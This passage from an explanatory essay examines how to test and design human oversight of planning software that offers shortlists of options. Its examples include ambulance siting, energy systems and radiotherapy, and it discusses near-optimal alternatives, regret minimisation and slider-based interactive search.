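International talks have also focused on weapons. In November 2026, the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty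 at once.

The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Even if the experts produce a treaty, it will probably say little about planning software, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets.

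### Do oversight rules make bad tools look acceptable?

Many laws don't cover the shortlist, but the policy scholar Ben Green raised a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies calling for people to oversee algorithms that governments use. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could depart from the software's advice, and others required meaningful human involvement.

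Green argued that the evidence shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. He concluded that the policies do harm by giving governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial tools. If critics say an algorithm is unfair, the agency can answer that a person makes the final decision. Responsibility for the tool's faults then shifts from the agency and the vendor to an official who is unlikely to catch them.

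Under his alternative, an agency must first justify using the algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public or its representatives must then review and approve that justification before the agency can use the tool. Before buying the software, the county would have to test whether officials notice bad shortlists, and it would have to publish the results.

One reply is that people are worse at some kinds of oversight than others. In the emissions experiment, they caught misspelt numbers far more often than broken rules. Green's argument is strong against a policy that expects an official to detect a flaw deep in a simulator, but weaker against one that expects her to notice a closed bridge. He could accept this, since his proposal would allow any oversight the agency can show is effective.

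Another reply is that the AI Act doesn't rely on oversight alone. High-risk systems must also meet other requirements, including those on accuracy, data and record-keeping, and Article 14 presents oversight as particularly important for risks that remain once those requirements are met. A company therefore can't defend inaccurate software by pointing to the official who checks it. This answers much of Green's complaint about high-risk systems, but it doesn't help with a policy simulation that isn't on the high-risk list.

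Green's alternative might not have done better either. The American lung policy went through years of public review and still took effect with the blood-type error in it, so institutions can overlook the same things as individuals. His proposal would still improve on a signature by making the agency produce evidence before anyone relies on the tool.

### How could anyone test compliance?

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) discuss the difficulty of producing that evidence in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*. An inspector can use a checklist, which is cheap but may show only that a reject button and a training course exist. Testing whether people catch mistakes takes far more time and money, and the test has to suit the workplace. They also ask when to repeat a test, since new software, new staff or a heavier workload could make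 the old result meaningless.

The override rate, the share of outputs that people reject, is easy to collect but can be misleading. Suppose software produces two bad shortlists in every 100. A careful official rejects those two, while a careless one rejects two at random and has only about a 4% chance of catching even one of the bad ones. Both have an override rate of 2%. A very low rate can mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking the lists. If managers set a target for rejections, staff can meet it by rejecting good lists.

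With shortlists, the rejection rate also fails to distinguish an official who always picks the top plan from one who studies all three and often picks the last, because neither has rejected anything. An inspector could learn more by checking how often an official picks the top plan, how long she takes and whether she asks for information that isn't on the screen. None of these measures alone can show that the official chose badly.

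A better test is to plant shortlists with known faults among genuine ones and see what she does. The good lists matter as much as the bad ones, because someone who rejects everything would otherwise get full marks:

| | Rejects, of 10 bad lists | Rejects, of 10 good lists |
|---|---|---|
| Official A | 8 | 1 |
| Official B | 8 | 8 |

Both catch eight bad lists, but B can't tell good from bad at all.

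If a test has only ten planted lists and an official catches six, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. A test of 100 lists is feasible for a manager who sees many shortlists a week, but the ambulance official sees one a year, so she would have to practise on invented cases. People who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, and they stay alert because they meet far more bad lists than they do at work. Tests are therefore likely to overstate how many bad lists people catch in practice. Planting faults in live decisions would be more realistic, but somebody would have to be certain of stopping each bad plan before it took effect.

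The choice of faults determines what the test measures. Including an eleventh ambulance tests whether the official reads the list, while using figures that ignore a closed bridge tests whether she connects the list with what she knows. To test for missing options, the inspector would have to remove a plan that experienced dispatchers consider clearly better and see whether she asks for more options. An official who always notices the extra ambulance could still fail to ask.

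When inspectors plant faults to test the person who picks, they can use only faults they agree on. They can all recognise a lung that would kill its recipient. But if they disagree about whether average speed matters more than the longest wait in a village, they have no correct answer to mark that person's choice against.

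## How can a shortlist be built so that the choice stays open?

A designer can make the shortlist more likely to include a plan the official would want, even if the criteria left out something the official cares about or weighed it differently than she would. This doesn't require agreement on the right answer.

### Nearly as good but very different

Many plans can score almost the same and still differ drastically. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Brill, Chang and Hopkins, 1982) treats this as an opportunity, because a plan with a slightly lower score may be much better on issues the model leaves out. Public planning always involves such issues, either because they are hard to quantify, nobody has thought of them, or the decision-makers haven't mentioned them.

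Their approach looks for near-optimal alternatives, options that score almost as well as the best one and may differ from it greatly in other respects. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. Find the best score, *f*\*.
2. Keep every plan that scores at least (1 − *s*) × *f*\*, where *s* is the slack, the share of the best score that people are willing to give up.
3. From those plans, show the ones that differ most from one another.

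Suppose the best ambulance plan would save 100 lives a year and the county sets *s* at 5%. The cut-off is then 0.95 × 100, or 95 lives.

| Plan | Lives saved | Sites (of ten) that differ from plan 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 99 | 1 |
| 3 | 99 | 1 |
| 4 | 97 | 6 |
| 5 | 95 | 7 |
| 6 | 94 | 9 |

Plan 6 misses the cut-off. A shortlist of the three highest-scoring plans would contain plans 1, 2 and 3, which are almost identical. Software that selects for differences starts with plan 1 and adds plan 5, the one least like it. It then adds plan 4 if that plan also differs from plan 5 at several sites. The rule in the wildfire game also kept every option close to the best one, but it did nothing to make the options differ.

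If the official picks plan 5, she gives up a predicted five lives a year, so she needs a good reason. She might have one if plan 5 is the only plan with a station across the river and she knows that the simulator ignores the closed bridge. Also, if each estimate is typically off by 20 deaths, a gap of five is very weak evidence of which plan is better.

The best score is probably an overestimate as well, because the search selects plans for their high scores. If plan 1 would really save only 90 lives, a plan with an accurate score of 92 would miss the cut-off despite being better. Analysts should rerun the simulation for the leading plans before they set the cut-off.

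The effect of a 5% slack also depends on what the score counts. If 300 patients die each year under the present arrangement, 200 would still die under plan 1. A 5% slack on deaths would accept any plan with up to 210 deaths, or at least 90 lives saved, which would readmit plan 6.

Slack can also keep plans that a Pareto filter removes. Brill (1979) warned in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* that when a model leaves something out, the best plan may look inferior on everything the model includes. South looked inferior to Central until somebody counted the longest village wait. It is 10% slower than Central and costs about 17% more. A slack of 20% on both criteria would therefore have kept it, but a slack of 5% would not.

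### Making the software look elsewhere

With 30 million plans, the software can't compare every pair. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, use penalties instead. Their software first finds the cheapest carbon-neutral energy system for Portugal. It then puts a penalty on whatever that design built, place by place, and solves a new problem:

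minimise *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … subject to *cost* ≤ (1 + *s*) × *lowest cost*

Each *x* is the amount of one technology in one place, and each *w* is its penalty, which grows as more designs use the technology. The slack is 10%, and it is added here because a lower cost is better. Some of the searches also push one feature, such as offshore wind, as high or as low as it will go. Together, all the searches produced 260 designs. A search for ambulance plans could likewise penalise sites that earlier plans had used.

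This method counts moving a wind farm to another region as a real difference, which makes sense because the neighbours would care. For the county, though, plans with different sites can have the same waits. Measuring differences in village waits instead would avoid such trivial alternatives, but it would miss any difference the simulator doesn't record, which is the kind this method is supposed to protect.

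### What residents did with 56,050 designs

Researchers have generated such alternatives far more often than they have shown them to the people affected. In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) showed alternatives to residents of Longyearbyen, an Arctic settlement on Svalbard that has replaced its coal plant with diesel generators. The researchers computed 56,050 possible energy systems and let residents explore them with five sliders, for wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. Moving one slider changes the range of the others, so nobody can choose a system that fails to meet the town's needs. The screen also shows the effects on seven measures, including cost, emissions and land use.

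In March 2024, 126 residents, about 5% of the population, tried the tool in places such as the grocery shop and the library, typically for 5 to 20 minutes. Those who said they cared about a measure did better on it, on average, than those who didn't, except on heating prices. The sliders therefore seem to have let people act on their priorities.

The costs are harder to interpret. The median resident chose a system 91% more expensive than the cheapest one, but when asked how much extra would be acceptable, the median answer was 15%. People may not have grasped the cost, or they may have expected Norway's government to pay, since it already subsidises the town heavily. The tool allowed systems up to 125% above the lowest cost, which is a loose use of "near-optimal". A limit of 15% would have matched the residents' median answer but excluded the systems most of them picked. Vågerö and colleagues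 suggest showing the cost as a personal utility bill.

The researchers' judgement also affected the results. About half the residents gave priority to low vulnerability, but the researchers had decided what that meant. They gave dependence on imports 50% of the weight, weather and heat storage 20% each, and complexity 10%. A resident who worried more about weather than imports had no slider to change those weights.

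Some residents wanted options the tool didn't offer, such as coal, nuclear power or lower consumption. The researchers had left out coal because of Norway's climate targets and nuclear power because even a small reactor would be too big for the town. These reasons are sensible, but near-optimal alternatives can only come from the set of options somebody has already defined.

### Limiting the largest loss

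Sometimes everyone agrees on the criteria, but the designer doesn't know how the official will weigh them. Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases*, propose a way to choose a list without asking her. The designer states a family of possible preferences and the number of options, *k*. For each preference, the loss from seeing only the list is

*loss* = (*best score in the whole space* − *best score on the list*) / *best score in the whole space*

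The software looks for the *k* options that make the largest loss in the family as small as possible. This loss is technically called regret.

Suppose there are four ambulance plans and room for two on the list:

| Plan | Minutes saved in the town | Minutes saved in the villages |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 10 | 0 |
| Market | 9 | 6 |
| Mill | 6 | 8 |
| Ridge | 0 | 10 |

The family contains every way of dividing the weight between town and villages, including putting all of it on one of them.

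| List | Largest loss | Who suffers it |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour and Market | 40% | Someone who counts only the villages |
| Harbour and Mill | 20% | Someone who counts only the villages |
| Harbour and Ridge | 33% | Someone who weighs both equally |
| Market and Mill | 20% | Someone who counts only the villages |
| Market and Ridge | 10% | Someone who counts only the town |
| Mill and Ridge | 40% | Someone who counts only the town |

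Harbour and Ridge are the most different pair, but they are poor options for an official who uses equal weights, since each scores 5 while Market scores 7.5. The best list is Market and Ridge, because nobody in the family loses more than 10%.

The calculation can also help a designer decide how long the list should be. In this example, the largest loss is 40% with the best single plan, 10% with the best pair and about 6% with the best three, so adding a second plan reduces the loss much more than adding a third.

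However, the guarantee covers only preferences in the family. Suppose the official requires a plan to save the villages at least seven minutes and, among the plans that do, wants the one that saves the town the most time. She would choose Mill, which saves the town six minutes. If the list has only Market and Ridge, her loss is (6 − 0) / 6, or 100%, because Market fails her requirement and Ridge saves the town no time. No set of weights can express her requirement, so the software didn't account for it. In the earlier example, a list of plans A and B loses nothing under any weights, but neither plan suits someone who wants both groups to gain.

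Extending the guarantee to more preferences helps only if they include the kind the chooser has. *GRMR* (2020) extends it to all linear preferences, including those with negative weights, but this still leaves out minimum requirements, which aren't linear. It also proves that finding the best list is NP-hard with three or more criteria, so no known method is always fast. In practice, software may have to produce a good list rather than the best one.

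A family of preferences can also be too large. *Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database* (2018) objects that judging a list by its worst case gives improbable preferences as much influence as common ones. Ridge is the best plan only for people who put more than three-quarters of the weight on the villages. If no official would do that, Market and Mill make a better list, because anyone who gives the town between 25% and about 85% of the weight loses nothing by choosing from those two. The paper proposes minimising the average loss instead. This requires someone to estimate how common each preference is, and the average can be low even when a few people lose a great deal.

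### Searching again after seeing the results

Both methods require the designer to make assumptions before the official sees anything. In an interactive search, the official looks at some results, changes what she is asking for and looks again. The lung committee's dashboard allowed this, and *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* reports that the same approach is now part of the redesign of kidney, pancreas, heart and liver allocation.

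Hospitals use a version of it to plan radiotherapy, where a dose strong enough to control a throat tumour can also damage the muscles used for swallowing. Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025), in *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization*, describe how one system works:

1. The planner selects the aims that may conflict, such as covering the tumour and sparing the muscles.
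2. The software computes a set of Pareto-efficient plans. For *N* aims it makes 3*N* + 1 plans, so 15 aims give 46.
3. Each aim gets a slider. Moving one blends the stored plans, updates the picture of the dose and shows how far the other sliders can still go.
4. The planner can lock a result, such as a safe dose to the spinal cord, and keep exploring.
5. The software converts the chosen blend into a plan that the machine can deliver, then recalculates the dose.

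If none of the options suits, the planner can change the aims and start again. Howard and colleagues replanned the treatment of ten past patients this way. The average dose fell by 2.0 gray (the unit of radiation dose) in the upper and middle swallowing muscles and by 3.4 gray in the lower ones. In return, three of the ten plans fell slightly short of the target for covering a lower-risk area around the tumour. The doses were calculated for patients who had already been treated, so the study can't show whether the new plans would have improved swallowing. No oncologist reviewed the new plans.

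For one patient, the researchers ran step 2 ten times with identical settings. In seven runs the dose limit for the upper and middle muscles was achievable, and in the other three the software indicated that it wasn't. An official could likewise be told that no plan can keep the far station when one more search would have found one. If a search finds such a plan 70% of the time, two independent searches both miss it 9% of the time, and three miss it about 3% of the time. Repeating a search before accepting that something is impossible therefore takes little effort and makes this mistake much less likely.

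### Does having control lead to better choices?

In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017), doctors used the sliders to make new plans for 22 of their own past patients. Specialist planners had made the original plans with similar software. Two weeks after making the new plans, the doctors compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which. They preferred their own plan for five patients and the planner's for 12, and had no preference for the other five.

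The difference was not statistically significant, and the doctors had little training with the sliders. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will prefer what they get by steering the search themselves. A second doctor who judged the ten prostate cases preferred the first doctor's plans by five to three, so the ratings also depended on the judge.

Having control did let the doctors use their medical judgement. In one brain tumour case, the doctor prioritised covering the tumour over keeping the brainstem dose within a fixed limit, which planners usually respect. The doctors also said seeing the trade-offs helped them understand the cases.

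People can also use sliders to set criteria for later cases. In *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* (Wheeler, West and colleagues, 2024), staff at a third centre did this for two hospitals. They discussed preferences with each hospital, then moved the sliders on earlier patients' plans, and the software stored the resulting weights. It then produced one plan automatically for each of 40 other patients. In a blind review, teams at the two hospitals judged 31 of the 40 better than the original plans.

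This is the most encouraging of the radiotherapy results, though some of the improvement may come from automation itself. A county board could similarly choose weights while looking at real trade-offs from past years, then commit to them before it knows which villages will benefit this year.

Lombardi and Pfenninger propose that software infer preferences from people's picks. It takes the five most popular designs, finds the features on which each one differs from the average by more than 15%, and searches for more designs with those features. So far they have tested this only with invented preferences, based partly on interviews. In real use, people might like a design for one feature and the software might copy another that they didn't care about. A design that only one village wanted might also never reach the top five, so the second search could leave out options that the first had included.

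### What the official should be able to do and see

A good list can still leave out what the official needs, so she also needs ways to question and change it. The evidence for these is uneven:

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reject the whole list | Everyone in the drone experiment could do this, so it couldn't measure the effect |
| Add an option | In the photograph experiment, people who could choose a label outside the list were less accurate |
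| Order a new search | Radiotherapy studies tested slider-based searches, with mixed results |
| Keep the present arrangement on the list | Proposed for shortlists, though a prototype US Army tool showed the user's own plan for comparison |
| Learn which limits removed what | Proposed |
| See the uncertainty beside each score | Proposed |
| Use a longer list | The drone experiment found no significant difference between two, four and six options |
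| See the options unranked | The drone experiment used unranked lists, but didn't compare them with ranked ones |
| Get an independent second list | Proposed |

"Proposed" here means that none of the studies described above tested the measure on people choosing from a shortlist.

Analysts should include the present arrangement when they rerun the finalists. They should also put known changes, such as the closed bridge, into every run, because the present arrangement may get worse too.

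Adding an option is more useful if the official doesn't have to design it herself. She could ask for the best plan that keeps a station across the river, and the software would hold that station fixed and search for the other nine sites. She might then learn that keeping the station means saving, say, 97 lives instead of 100.

The software could count how many plans each limit removed. Suppose a rule that every ambulance must be within 15 minutes of the hospital removed 200,000 plans. Of these, 5,000 met every other limit, and 40 of those kept the far station. The official could then consider whether the rule is worth keeping. The Longyearbyen tool provided some of this information by shading the unavailable part of each slider red. People could see that some values were out of reach, but not which limit was responsible.

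Showing a separate range for each plan's score can mislead. Suppose North's average response time is between 7 and 9 minutes in most simulated years and another plan's is between 7.3 and 9.3. The ranges overlap, so the plans look equal. But a bad winter slows both plans, so if the program replays the same calls under each, North may be faster in 95 years out of 100. The screen should therefore show the difference between plans and how often their order reverses. It should also name the simulator's known gaps, such as the closed bridge, which the range doesn't reflect.

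For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked tests that an AI had graded, then designed an interface for that task. The experts wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI decides, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with colleagues and the AI. They felt that checking every test individually was ineffective and frustrating. The workshops didn't test whether the designs would help people catch mistakes.

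### How many options, and in what order?

The loss calculation shows how much a longer list could help, but the official only has time to study so many plans. A reasonable compromise is to show her a few very different plans first and let her open close variants of any she likes. For example, she could decide whether to keep the far station before comparing places to put the tenth ambulance.

A list with the highest score at the top is still ranked, even without a "recommended" badge. When all the plans are within the slack, sorting them by score overemphasizes small differences. The software could instead shuffle the order for each user or group the plans by what they do. The official should still see the scores, because a gap of five lives may be real.

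A second list can show the person choosing plans that the first search missed. The county could get one by giving another team the goals but not the first list. Differences between the lists would be a reason to investigate, but agreement would be reassuring only if the teams had used different data and assumptions. The six lung simulations, for example, agreed about type O patients because they shared an error. A second team costs more than a second run of the same simulator, but it may catch mistakes that the simulator would repeat.

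### Time, and the temptation to keep searching

In the study by Howard and colleagues, computing and exploring the plans took an average of 40 minutes per patient, including 27 minutes with the sliders. They considered this too long for every patient and suggested keeping the approach for complex cases. However, *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* reports a median of 37 minutes of active planning for stomach cancer with this approach, compared with 91 minutes by the usual method.

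Having many sliders also makes the task harder. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* notes that the result varies noticeably with the doctor's experience and that beginners find choosing demanding. An official who plans ambulances once a year will always be close to a beginner, so she may need an analyst to help her. In Longyearbyen, as far as the researchers know, nobody read the information sheet, but many residents asked the researchers questions.

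People can also misuse the right to reject a list. An official who wants to close the far station could keep ordering searches until one produces a list in which every plan closes it. If each search has a 30% chance of producing such a list, five searches have an 83% chance of producing at least one. She could then say that the software left her no alternative. Someone who benefits from the present arrangement could reject every list to keep it in place.

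The county could record every search, including its settings and the lists she rejected, and send the decision to the full board after a second rejection. She could still ask for another search when she has a good reason, but both steps would make it harder to present the last list as the only one.

A commander may have only a minute to choose, which is too short for any of this. But his staff could explore the trade-offs before the operation and prepare a few very different plans, with an agreed fallback in case he rejects them all.
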